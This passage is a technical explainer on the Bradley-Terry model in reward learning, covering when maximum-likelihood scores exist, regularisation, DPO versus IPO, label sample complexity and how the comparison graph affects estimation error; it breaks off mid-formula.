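Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a rule for each pair of items, A and B. If chains of wins run in both directions, the fitted probability that A wins lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs only from A to B, that probability is exactly 1. If no chain runs either way, every probability fits equally well. They also warn that a fitting program usually reaches its iteration limit because some of the estimates don't exist. The program still returns numbers,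 but their size depends on when it stopped.

A developer can't guarantee Ford's condition by choosing the pairs well, because it also depends on which items win. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that we can check the condition only after collecting the labels, so statisticians look for comparison graphs and true scores that make it likely to hold. Large gaps between true scores make it less likely. With only two items, the condition fails if every comparison goes the same way. This happens 28% of the time with ten comparisons and a true gap of 2, and about half the time with a gap of 5, even with a hundred comparisons.

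### One prompt, one pair, one label

Ford's condition is easy to meet when people compare a few items many times, as on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different language models. Sun and colleagues cite a dataset from it with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appears in over 26,000 comparisons on average.

Reward learning datasets often have few comparisons per response. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 comparisons over 320,000 responses, according to Fang and colleagues, so a typical response appears once. If every response had its own free score, the data would split into about 160,000 unconnected pairs. Each pair's scores could be shifted by a separate constant without changing the fit, and the maximum-likelihood gap within each pair would be infinite.

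Fang and colleagues add that disconnected pairs are not a problem when one function produces all the scores. For example, suppose each of 100 prompts has one response with an apology and one without, and the reward is a weight $w$ for an apology and zero otherwise. Labellers choose the apology for 73 prompts. Each pair has only one label, but all 100 labels help determine the same weight, and the best fit is $w = \log(73/27)$, or about 1. The 27 contrary labels keep $w$ finite even though each concerns a different prompt.

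If all 100 labellers had chosen the apology, $w$ would have been infinite. Butler and Whelan build on results from the 1980s about logistic regression that cover any reward that is a weighted sum of features. The estimate is finite and unique unless the weights can move in some direction without lowering the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's in any pair.

Large neural networks can often rank every training pair correctly. Once a reward model does so, doubling the weights of its final layer doubles the score gap in every pair and lowers the loss. Sharing weights across responses therefore isn't always enough to keep the scores finite, and they may stay finite only because the developer stops training or penalises large weights.

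Early stopping also affects the size of the gaps. Suppose a pair has one label and a free gap that starts at zero, and each training step widens the gap by 0.01 times $1-\sigma(\Delta)$. The gap is about 2.2 after 1,000 steps, 4.6 after 10,000 and 6.9 after 100,000. These numbers reflect how long training lasted, since one label can't show how strongly people prefer the response. In a real reward model, conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gap somewhat.

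### What a penalty or a prior adds

A ridge penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$ to the total loss, where $\lambda$ sets how heavily large scores count. The penalty grows faster than the loss falls, so a finite and unique minimum always exists, whatever the labels are. With two items and the single label "A beats B", the result depends heavily on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Fitted gap | Predicted probability that A beats B |
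|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 |

Every row uses the same label. If A won all ten comparisons with $\lambda = 1$, the gap would be 2.13, the same as for one label with $\lambda = 0.1$. A fixed penalty has less effect as the number of labels grows.

In Bayesian terms, the developer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the scores before seeing any labels. Fang and colleagues explain that, with a Gaussian prior, the most probable scores given the labels are the same scores that a ridge penalty produces. Here $\lambda$ is one divided by the prior's variance, so $\lambda = 0.01$ means expecting scores to typically lie within about 10 of zero.

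Another kind of prior works like extra data. For example, the developer could add an imaginary item with a score of zero and pretend that each real item beat it once and lost to it once. A chain of wins then runs from any item to any other through the imaginary one, so Ford's condition always holds. For the single label "A beats B", this prior gives a score gap of 1.06 and a 0.74 probability that A beats B.

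Both remedies also produce predictions where there is no evidence. In the four-item example, when the only labels are that A beat B and C beat D, a ridge penalty gives A and C equal scores. The fitted model then predicts that A beats C with probability 0.5 and, with $\lambda = 1$, that A beats D with probability 0.66, though nobody has compared either pair. The penalty centres each group on zero, which in effect assumes that the two groups are equally good on average. A developer who sees only the fitted scores can't tell these predictions from ones based on labels.

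### The constant that remains for every prompt

Shared weights and regularisation give every response a definite score, but the comparisons still leave one thing open. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues note that if $r(x,y)$ fits a set of comparisons, then

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

fits them equally well for any function $C$ of the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $C(x)$ disappears from the gap. A neural network does settle on some value for each prompt, but no label tests whether that value is right.

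The constant $C(x)$ is often harmless. Best-of-N compares responses to one prompt, so the constant shifts all their scores equally and the same response wins. It also cancels in the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because it multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{C(x)/\beta}$. When two policies are tested on the same prompts, the constants cancel in the difference between their average rewards.

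Developers cannot reliably compare scores across prompts. A reward of 3 for a medical answer and 1 for a poem does not show that the medical answer is better, so a rule that blocks every response scoring below 2 would have no sound basis. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that applications relying on such comparisons, including safety filters and deciding which model should handle a request, need an additional calibration step to convert scores into probabilities.

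*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software agents partly on comparisons of their own attempts, handles this problem by using only relative positions. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to attempts at the same task that had the same outcome, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes the constant, but dividing by the standard deviation also discards how far apart the attempts were, so a group of nearly equal attempts gets the same spread as a very uneven one. A later step reduces the smallest of these differences to zero.

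The constant also matters when developers combine several reward models by taking the lowest score each response receives. Suppose one model gives A and B scores of 2 and 0, while another gives them 0 and 1. Add 3 to both of the second model's scores and the lowest scores are 2 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. Subtract 3 instead and they are −3 and −2, so B wins. Neither change affects how well the second model fits its labels. (Averaging the two models would avoid the problem.)

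Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty on $(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2$, which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards an average of zero. The minimum and median then become usable. But a pair of excellent answers to one prompt and a pair of terrible answers to another will each average about zero, so the scores still don't measure absolute quality. The penalty also doesn't keep the gap finite, since scores of 100 and −100 add up to zero.

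### When infinite gaps override the KL penalty

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the KL penalty, which should keep a policy close to the reference policy, fails when preferences are unanimous. Under the exact solution, the odds of the policy producing $y_1$ rather than $y_2$ are the reference policy's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. If people always prefer $y_1$, the gap is infinite and the policy never produces $y_2$, for any finite $\beta$.

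People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of their labels is often unanimous. A single label always is, and if 80% of people prefer $y_1$, three labels are unanimous 52% of the time.

Azar and colleagues expect this to affect direct preference optimisation more than a pipeline with a separate reward model. They prove that the two approaches have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimum at finite scores, even if the preferences don't fit the model. When there is no such minimum, the resulting policy depends on the details of training. In practice, developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so the gaps between its scores are finite and the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to underfit, although developers can stop training early.

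Their alternative begins with a more general objective. Omitting the prompt, the policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the compared responses and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing the log-odds for $\Psi$ gives the usual method. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 then adds 0.41 to the objective, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. Azar and colleagues use the identity function instead, $\Psi(q) = q$, so the same two improvements add 0.1 and 0.009. Nothing in the objective can become infinite, and it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model.

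The resulting method is identity preference optimisation (IPO). Direct preference optimisation keeps widening the gap between the log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the chosen and rejected responses. IPO penalises the squared distance between that gap and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. When there are two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and $y_1$ is always preferred, IPO gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$, 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 at $\beta = 10$. Direct preference optimisation gives it a probability of 1 in all three cases.

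The experiments used equally small problems. With three responses and one label per pair, all consistent with a single order, direct preference optimisation converged on the top response at every $\beta$ tested. It also drove the probability of a response that had never won to zero. Responses that win or lose all their comparisons violate Ford's condition. The experiments confirm the argument but don't show how much it matters for a language model, where shared weights and early stopping also limit the gaps between scores. Azar and colleagues left testing this on language models to later work.

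*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for aiming for the same gap on every pair (1/2 after multiplying by $\beta$). This pushes too hard on pairs that people find nearly equal and too little on pairs with a clear winner. That is a real drawback, but a single label can't show which kind of pair it came from. The information has to come from elsewhere, such as a reward model trained on similar pairs.

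*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that neither method handles the KL penalty properly, because the set of compared responses differs from the set the reference policy can produce. Azar and colleagues give an example in their appendix. Suppose the reference policy can produce three responses, but people compare only the first two. IPO's loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two and leaves the third free. If people always choose the first and $\beta = 1$, probabilities of 0.62, 0.38 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90. A bounded objective therefore does not solve the problem of unlinked groups.

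Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them by favouring responses on which the policies agree. They prove that, when each response has its own entry in a table, the data need to cover only the one good policy used as the standard, not every policy that training might reach.

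## How does the error shrink as comparisons are added?

When the labels determine the scores, the error in a fitted score gap usually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. For a given number of labels, the error depends on how one-sided people's preferences are and how many parameters the developer has to estimate at once.

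### One pair of responses

Suppose $n$ people compare A and B, and each independently chooses A with probability $p$. The fitted gap is the log-odds of the observed share. To see how far it strays from the true gap, go back to the pushes in training. At the true gap, a label for A pushes the gap up by $1-p$ and a label for B pushes it down by $p$. The pushes average zero, and their variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

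In a sample of $n$ labels the pushes don't cancel exactly. They leave a total push with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, and the gap moves until they balance. Widening the gap by a small amount $t$ raises the predicted probability by $p(1-p)t$, because $p(1-p)$ is also the slope of the logistic curve, and this lowers the total push by $np(1-p)t$. The typical error is the value of $t$ that cancels the leftover push:

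$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}{np(1-p)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

Statisticians call $p(1-p)$ the Fisher information in one label. It is highest, at 0.25, when people split evenly, and it falls towards zero as they approach unanimity. With 100 labels:

| True preference for A | True gap | Information per label | Standard error of the gap | Standard error of the probability | Chance that all 100 labels agree |
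|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | almost 0 |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.04 | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.03 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 37% |

As preferences become more one-sided, the reward gap gets harder to estimate, even though the probability gets easier. For example, a probability estimate between 0.98 and 0.995 is precise, but it corresponds to a gap anywhere from 3.9 to 5.3. The last row also understates the error in the gap, because more than a third of such samples are unanimous and give an infinite estimate.

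The order of two responses takes fewer labels to learn when more people agree on it. If 90% of people prefer A, the majority of three labels is right 97% of the time, compared with only 57% if 55% prefer A. Pukdee and colleagues remark that a reward with large margins is easier to learn, which is clearly true of the order, though not of the size of the gaps between rewards.

When two responses are almost equally preferred, it takes many labels to tell which one people prefer. Distinguishing a preference of 0.55 from an even split at two standard errors takes 400 labels, because the standard error of the observed share, about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, has to fall to 0.025. Even then the test succeeds only about half the time, because the observed share falls below 0.55 as often as above it. An 80% chance of success takes nearly 800 labels, and distinguishing 0.51 from 0.50 at two standard errors takes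 10,000. At 400 labels per pair, the 160,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF would cover 400 pairs.

A small error in the gap can have a large effect on the trained policy. Under the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, an error of $t$ in the gap multiplies the odds between the two responses by $e^{t/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.2 makes the odds of one response over the other 7.4 times what they should be.

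### Many items at once

Let $m$ be the number of items and $n$, as before, the number of labels. Classical maximum likelihood theory assumes the number of unknowns stays fixed as the data grow. Here each new item adds an unknown score, so $n$ can grow without limit while each item still has only a few labels.

When new comparisons also bring in new responses, the estimate can converge to the wrong answer even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose A scores 1 above B, but people never compare the two directly. They compare each of a very large number of other responses once with A and once with B. A response that wins or loses both comparisons adds no information about the gap between A and B, because the fit can make that response's score arbitrarily high or low. Among the responses that split their comparisons, 73% lose to A and beat B. The fit places each of these halfway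 between A and B, so the 73% determines half the gap. That half comes out as 1, which makes the estimated gap 2. Adding more responses doesn't correct this, since each one adds an unknown score along with its two labels. Fang and colleagues mention similar difficulties with exam data, where a model of the same form compares large numbers of students with far fewer questions, or the reverse.

In 1999 Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao proved that maximum likelihood avoids this problem when people compare every item with every other, provided the range of the scores doesn't grow too fast. The largest error among all $m$ scores then tends to zero as $m$ grows, because each item takes part in $m-1$ comparisons, which gives more evidence about each score. If all the true scores are equal and each pair has one label, the standard error of a score is about $2/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.2 for 100 items and 0.06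 for 1,000. The largest of the 1,000 errors would typically be about 0.2.

Comparing every pair of 1,000 items once takes 499,500 comparisons. In 2020 Han and colleagues proved that a random selection of pairs is enough if each pair of $m$ items is included with the same probability, of order $(\log m)^3/m$. That is about a third of all pairs when $m$ is 1,000. By 2022 other proofs had lowered the probability to order $(\log m)/m$, or 0.7% of pairs.

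Every fitted score depends on every label, which complicates these proofs. According to Fang and colleagues, researchers handle this by removing one item and all its comparisons, then fitting the other items again. The new scores can't depend on the removed item's labels, so the researchers can treat those labels as new data. They then show that putting the item back hardly changes the other scores.

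This order of growth cannot be reduced. With $\log m$ opponents on average, an item has about a $1/m$ chance of having none, so about one of the $m$ items would have no comparisons. The order omits a constant factor that matters, so the table gives approximate figures for 1,000 items with equal true scores and one label per selected pair.

| Share of pairs compared | Opponents per item | Total comparisons | Items with no opponents | Items that win or lose every comparison | Typical error in a compared pair's gap |
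|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 7 | 3,450 | 1 | 61 | infinite |
| 1.4% | 14 | 6,900 | 0.001 | 2 | usually infinite |
| 2.8% | 28 | 13,800 | almost 0 | 0.002 | about 0.5 |
| 100% | 999 | 499,500 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.09 |

An item that wins or loses every comparison violates Ford's condition, so the estimate becomes finite only when the number of comparisons is several times the threshold. Even then, the estimated reward gaps between items are imprecise.

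Nihar Shah and colleagues extended the theory in 2016 to any fixed set of compared pairs. One measure they use is the squared error in the gap, averaged over the comparisons that people made. For scores within a fixed range, the minimax error, which is the best possible method's error on the least favourable true scores, is of order $m/n$, and maximum likelihood achieves that order. If all the true scores are equal, the average squared error is about $4(m-1)/n$, which for two items is the square of the standard error above. A typical gap error of 0.2 therefore takes about 100 labels per item, and 0.1 takes about 400. The error on pairs that nobody compared also depends on the shape of the comparison graph.

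### Rewards that are linear in known features

A developer who fits a reward function estimates a fixed number of weights and doesn't need 100 labels for every response. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed the simplest case, in which the reward is a sum of $d$ known features multiplied by unknown weights $\theta$, so $r(x,y) = \theta^\top f(x,y)$. The features $f(x,y)$ could be the numbers that a language model calculates just before its final layer.

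Their bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any $\lambda > 0$:

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true weight vector and $\hat\theta$ is the maximum likelihood estimate among vectors of length at most $B$ whose entries sum to zero. The limit on length keeps the estimate finite. $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If $z_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, then

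$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top, \qquad \|v\|_M = \sqrt{v^\top M v}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the left side of the bound is the square root of the average squared gap error over the training comparisons. Shah and colleagues used the same measure, but with $m$ scores instead of $d$ weights. In this bound, $\lambda$ can be zero when the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights can vary. Otherwise, a positive $\lambda$ handles the directions they leave out.

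The remaining symbol is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2LB} + e^{-2LB}},$$

where $L$ is the greatest length of any feature vector. Rewards then lie between $-LB$ and $LB$, so a gap can be as large as $2LB$, and $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic curve at that gap. The lemma as printed has $LB$ in the exponents, but its proof uses $2LB$, and so does the paper's version for nonlinear rewards. If $R = 2LB$ is the largest possible gap, the bound on the error grows like $e^R$, and the number of labels it requires for a given accuracy grows like $e^{2R}$.

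### Is the exponential real?

The proof follows the same steps as the calculation for one pair. The leftover push, now spread over $d$ directions, is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ in size, and dividing it by the curvature of the loss gives the error. But Zhu and colleagues use $\gamma$, the smallest curvature any pair could have, for every pair. They also use a fixed limit on the size of the pushes, although pushes vary less when preferences are one-sided. For a single pair with a preference of 0.99 and 100 labels, this reasoning gives an error of 10, ignoring $C$, while the standard error is 1.

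The difference is much greater at realistic sizes. With 160,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, a common width for a language model with about 8 billion parameters, the bound without $C$ is about 1.5 if the largest possible gap is 2, about 24 if it is 5, and about 3,500 if it is 10. If all the compared responses were equally good, the typical gap error would be about 0.32 in each case. The bound shows how the error falls with $n$ and rises with $d$, but developers can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

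Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the reward lost by acting on the estimate, and it matches their method's dependence on $d$ and $n$. The bound doesn't show that the exponential is necessary, because all the problems in the proof have $B = 1$ and features of length at most 1, so $1/\gamma$ is at most about 9.5.

Some exponential growth in the number of labels is unavoidable when people compare only responses whose rewards are far apart. The information in each label falls like $e^{-R}$ as the reward gap $R$ grows, so measuring the gap directly takes a number of labels that grows like $e^R$. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that the error in the reward is roughly the error in the preference probability divided by the slope of the logistic curve. A probability error of 0.009 changes the estimated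 gap by about 0.04 near an even split, but by 2.3 between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999.

Estimating a large gap takes fewer labels if people compare responses whose scores are closer together. Suppose A scores 10 above K. With direct comparisons, it takes about 22,000 labels to bring the standard error of the gap down to 1. Suppose four other responses lie between them, at steps of 2. If people compare only neighbours, with the labels divided equally among the five pairs, about 240 labels in total give the same standard error for the whole gap.

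### Methods that avoid the worst case

Chen and colleagues use a similar idea in online training, where the developer keeps collecting labels on new responses as the policy improves. Each comparison pairs a response from the policy in training with one from a second policy, called the sampler, which stays fixed for a while. If the sampler is poor, the policy in training soon wins almost every time, and further labels can't show how to improve it. The algorithm then makes that policy the new sampler and starts another round.

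Within a round, the algorithm adds a bonus for policies that could win often against the sampler, instead of the more usual bonus for policies that could have a high reward. The proof can then bound errors in probability, which don't grow with the range of rewards. These errors can be converted back to rewards when the policy's response scores no more than 1 above the sampler's, because the reward the policy loses by not giving the best response is then at most $20R$ times the corresponding loss in its probability of beating the sampler. Each round produces a policy better than its sampler by at least a constant amount, so about $R$ rounds are enough to meet this condition.

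The total number of labels needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy is then proportional to $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. $R^7$ is smaller than $e^{2R}$ for a range of 10 (10 million against 485 million) but larger for a range of 5 (about 78,000 against 22,000). This comparison ignores the constants, and the guarantee covers the quality of a policy trained online, not the accuracy of a reward fitted to existing data. The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, though the appendix relaxes this.

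The experiments show a smaller benefit than the theory might suggest. Chen and colleagues simplified the bonus to save computing time and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model in place of human raters. On new prompts from the same source, their method had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for repeated direct preference optimisation.

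A separate test gives more direct evidence about the choice of opponent. After the third round, the trained model beat the original one 91.2% of the time when both responses in each comparison came from the current policy, and 89.4% of the time when one response came from the original model. Chen and colleagues also describe a large advantage in average reward for the first method, but the third-round averages in their table are higher for the second.

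Another approach is to analyze each pair using its own slope instead of the worst possible one. Researchers had done this for linear rewards by 2025. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends it to other reward functions, again for online learning. A comparison is called saturated when its outcome is nearly certain. If the true gap is 5 and the current estimate is 8, the estimate predicts one contrary label in about 3,000, while the true rate is one in 150. A few dozen labels would rarely expose this large error.

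Their algorithm first fits a reward $r_1$ by maximum likelihood and picks its highest-scoring response, $a$. It then considers every reward function $r$ that fits the past labels almost as well, and chooses the opponent $b$ and the function $r$ that together maximise

$$r_1(b) + 2\Big[\big(r_1(a)-r_1(b)\big) - \big(r(a)-r(b)\big)\Big].$$

The first term favours opponents that already seem good, and the second favours those for which another plausible reward function gives a much less favourable gap for $a$.

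The analysis separates rounds with small gap errors from rounds with large ones. The small-error rounds account for most of the reward lost in the long run, and the loss from them depends only polynomially on the reward range. The number of large-error rounds can be exponential in the range, but it grows only logarithmically with the total number of rounds. The exponential term therefore eventually becomes unimportant, though this may take a very long time. For example, with rewards between −5 and 5, the inverse slope at the largest gap is about 22,000, while a main term that grows like the square root of the number of rounds would be only 1,000 after a million rounds, before constants.

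### What the rates assume

All of these rates for many responses assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. The rates for reward functions also assume that the true reward is among the functions the developer can fit. If either assumption fails, the rate describes only how quickly the estimate approaches the closest available model.

The rates also assume that the labels are independent. If 100 labels on an evenly split pair come from ten raters who give ten each, and two labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 labels carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. The standard error of the gap is then 0.33 instead of 0.20. Pairs taken from the same ranking are not independent either. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to such pairs still works, but $n$ in their bound is the number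 of rankings, not pairs. They also show that, with enough data, fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more accurate than splitting it into pairs.

Fang and colleagues point out that the usual analysis also assumes that the choice of pairs is unrelated to the items' scores. This assumption fails in a knockout tournament, where winners play other winners, and in online training, where earlier labels determine which responses people see next. Proofs for online methods have to account for that dependence.

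The linear bound applies when the features are fixed and training estimates only the final weights. Developers usually train the whole network, so the features also depend on the labels and $d$ is no longer the number of unknowns. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and their bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that doesn't shrink to zero however many comparisons people make. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove it.

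## How does the choice of compared pairs change the error?

The choice of compared pairs can change the error greatly, even when the responses and the number of labels stay the same. Labels on one pair also help estimate the reward gaps in other pairs, and how much they help depends on which pairs people compared. Statisticians calculate this effect by treating the comparisons as an electrical circuit.

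### Comparisons as a circuit

Each label on a pair carries information $p(1-p)$. The pair's total information is the sum over its labels, and the variance of a gap estimated from that pair alone is one divided by this total. In the circuit, the total information is the conductance of a wire between the two responses, and the variance is the wire's resistance.

Suppose people compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The estimated reward gap between A and C is then the sum of the two estimated gaps, and because their errors are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances. If people also compare A with C directly, there are two independent estimates of the same gap, and the inverse variance of their best weighted average is the sum of their inverse variances. Variances therefore combine in the same way as electrical resistances in series and in parallel.

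Given enough labels, maximum likelihood combines them in this way across the whole network. The variance of any estimated gap is then the effective resistance between the two responses, which is the resistance a meter connected to those two points would measure. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove this for large numbers of items, provided the comparisons connect them well enough.

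In this example, 120 labels compare four responses of nearly equal quality, so each label carries information of 0.25. The table shows the standard errors of the most and least accurately estimated reward gaps under five ways of dividing the labels among pairs.

| Division of the 120 labels | Most accurate gap | Least accurate gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 on each of the six pairs | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Ring: 30 each on A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A | 0.32 | 0.37 (A–C and B–D) |
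| Star: 40 each on A–B, A–C and A–D | 0.32 | 0.45 (between B, C and D) |
| Chain: 40 each on A–B, B–C and C–D | 0.32 | 0.55 (A–D) |
| Bridge: 58 each on A–B and C–D, 4 on B–C | 0.26 | 1.07 (A–D) |

In the first design, the 20 labels on A and B have a conductance of 5, which alone would give a standard error of 0.45. The routes through C and D each add 2.5, so labels on other pairs provide half of the information about A and B. The total conductance is 10, which lowers the standard error to 0.32.

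In the chain, each link has a resistance of 0.1. The two ends are three links apart, so the variance of their gap is 0.3 and its standard error is 0.55. Reducing the standard error to 0.32 would take 360 labels instead of 120.

The four labels on the bridge have a conductance of 1, so every estimated gap across it has a standard error of about 1.0 or slightly more. More labels on A–B and C–D would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave the error at 1.0. The formula also underestimates the error with so few labels. If each response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, four labels all agree one time in eight, and the estimated gap is then infinite.

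A developer who tests the fitted scores on new labels for the same pairs, in the same proportions, could easily miss this problem. All five designs will look about equally good, because the squared error of the compared gaps, averaged over the labels, is 0.1 in each. This is the $4(m-1)/n$ from the previous section, with $m$ items and $n$ labels. In the bridge design, the squared error is 0.07 for 116 labels and 1.0 for the other four labels. The designs differ in their error on the gaps that people rarely or never compared.

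Han and colleagues also state the classical result that adding a wire to a circuit never raises the resistance between any two points. Extra comparisons therefore never make the gap between two scores less certain if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. If the model is wrong, extra comparisons can still change the values the scores converge to, as near-copies of a response did.

The best design also depends on the scores. If the four responses have scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0, comparisons between responses with very different scores carry little information, so the chain does better than spreading the labels over all six pairs. The standard error of the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 0.85 with the chain and 0.98 with all six pairs.

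### The error that the labels rule out least

The graph Laplacian is a matrix that describes the whole circuit. Each diagonal entry is the total information in all the comparisons that involve one response, and each other entry is minus the information in one pair. For the bridge design, with the responses in the order A, B, C, D, it is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 14.5 & -14.5 & 0 & 0 \\ -14.5 & 15.5 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 15.5 & -14.5 \\ 0 & 0 & -14.5 & 14.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

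The variance of the gap between items $i$ and $j$ is $x^\top L^{\dagger} x$, where $x$ has 1 in position $i$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The pseudoinverse $L^\dagger$ acts as an inverse once we ignore the constant we can add to every score.

Now let $v$ be a list of errors, one for each score, and let $c_{ij}$ be the information in the pair $i$ and $j$. Then

$$v^\top L v = \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2,$$

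and half of this is roughly how much the errors raise the total loss above its minimum. Adding the same error to every score doesn't raise the loss at all, so the smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is always zero. The second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is the lowest value of $v^\top L v$ among errors that sum to zero and whose squares sum to one. It measures how strongly the labels rule out the pattern of errors that they rule out least. If the comparisons leave the items in unlinked groups, $\lambda_2$ is zero.

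For the four responses, $\lambda_2$ is 20 when people compare all six pairs, 5.9 for the chain and 0.97 for the bridge. The bridge design is least able to rule out an error close to adding 0.5 to the scores of A and B and subtracting 0.5 from those of C and D. This error raises the total loss by only about 0.5, because it changes the predictions for four labels. When people compare all six pairs, the same error changes the predictions for 80 labels and raises the loss by about 10.

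No division of the labels could raise $\lambda_2$ above 20. The eigenvalues always sum to 60, twice the total information, and $\lambda_2$ is largest when the three non-zero eigenvalues are equal. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues use this argument to find near-optimal designs in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the preprint of the 2016 work behind the $m/n$ rate above.

The variance of every gap is at most $2/\lambda_2$. This bound is exact when people compare all six pairs equally often, but it can be far too high for larger networks. Suppose 100 items form two groups of 50. People compare every pair within each group but only one pair across the groups, and each compared pair provides one unit of information. The bound is then above 50, while the largest variance of any gap is about 1.1. The bound is so high because an error in the one comparison across groups shifts all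 100 scores, and $\lambda_2$ depends on the sum of their squared errors, while a gap involves only two scores.

### Larger sets of items

The shape of the comparison graph affects the error more as the number of items grows. The table applies the circuit formula to 100 equally good items, with 40,000 labels divided equally among the compared pairs.

| Compared pairs | Labels per pair | Standard error of the least accurate gap |
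|---|---|---|
| All 4,950 | 8 | 0.10 |
| Star: one item with each of the others | 404 | 0.14 |
| Ring | 400 | 0.50 |
| Two groups of 50, joined by one pair | 16 | 0.51 |
| Chain | 404 | 0.99 |

The chain would need about 99 times as many labels to match the accuracy of comparing all pairs. Shah and colleagues prove similar differences for the best method when the scores are least favourable. The squared error, summed over all items, is of order $m^2/n$ for the complete graph and the star, and at least of order $m^3/n$ for the ring, the chain and the two joined groups. In their simulations with the Thurstone model, the complete graph and the star had the lowest errors, and the chain and the joined groups had the highest.

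The star's good result depends on the central item being about as good as the others. If the central item scores 4 higher, each label carries about one fourteenth as much information and the errors are almost four times as large. An expander, a network with few links per item but no bottleneck, avoids relying on one item and reaches the same order of error. Shah and colleagues prefer it to the complete graph when labels are scarce because it has far fewer pairs to compare.

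Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, study a slightly different case, in which people compare each selected pair $k$ times. They fit scores to the observed log-odds by least squares and prove that the relative error in the strengths grows at most like $\sqrt{R_{\max}/k}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest resistance. They also prove that no other method could do much better. This error grows like $\sqrt{m}$ for a chain but hardly grows for a star or a two-dimensional grid.

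This result also shows how loose earlier bounds were. When two groups of items are joined by a long chain of comparisons, and every pair within each group is compared, an earlier bound on the error grew like $m^{3.5}$, while the new one grows like $\sqrt{m}$. With 100 items, the first is 10 million and the second is 10, ignoring constants. However, the proof requires $k$ to exceed a multiple of the number of links on paths between two items. For a complete graph of 100 items, that means thousands of labels on every pair, far more than preference datasets have.

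Han and colleagues allow as little as one label per pair. If the range of true scores is limited and $\lambda_2$ grows fast enough with $m$, the error in every gap is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log m} + \frac{(\log m)^2}{\lambda_2},$$

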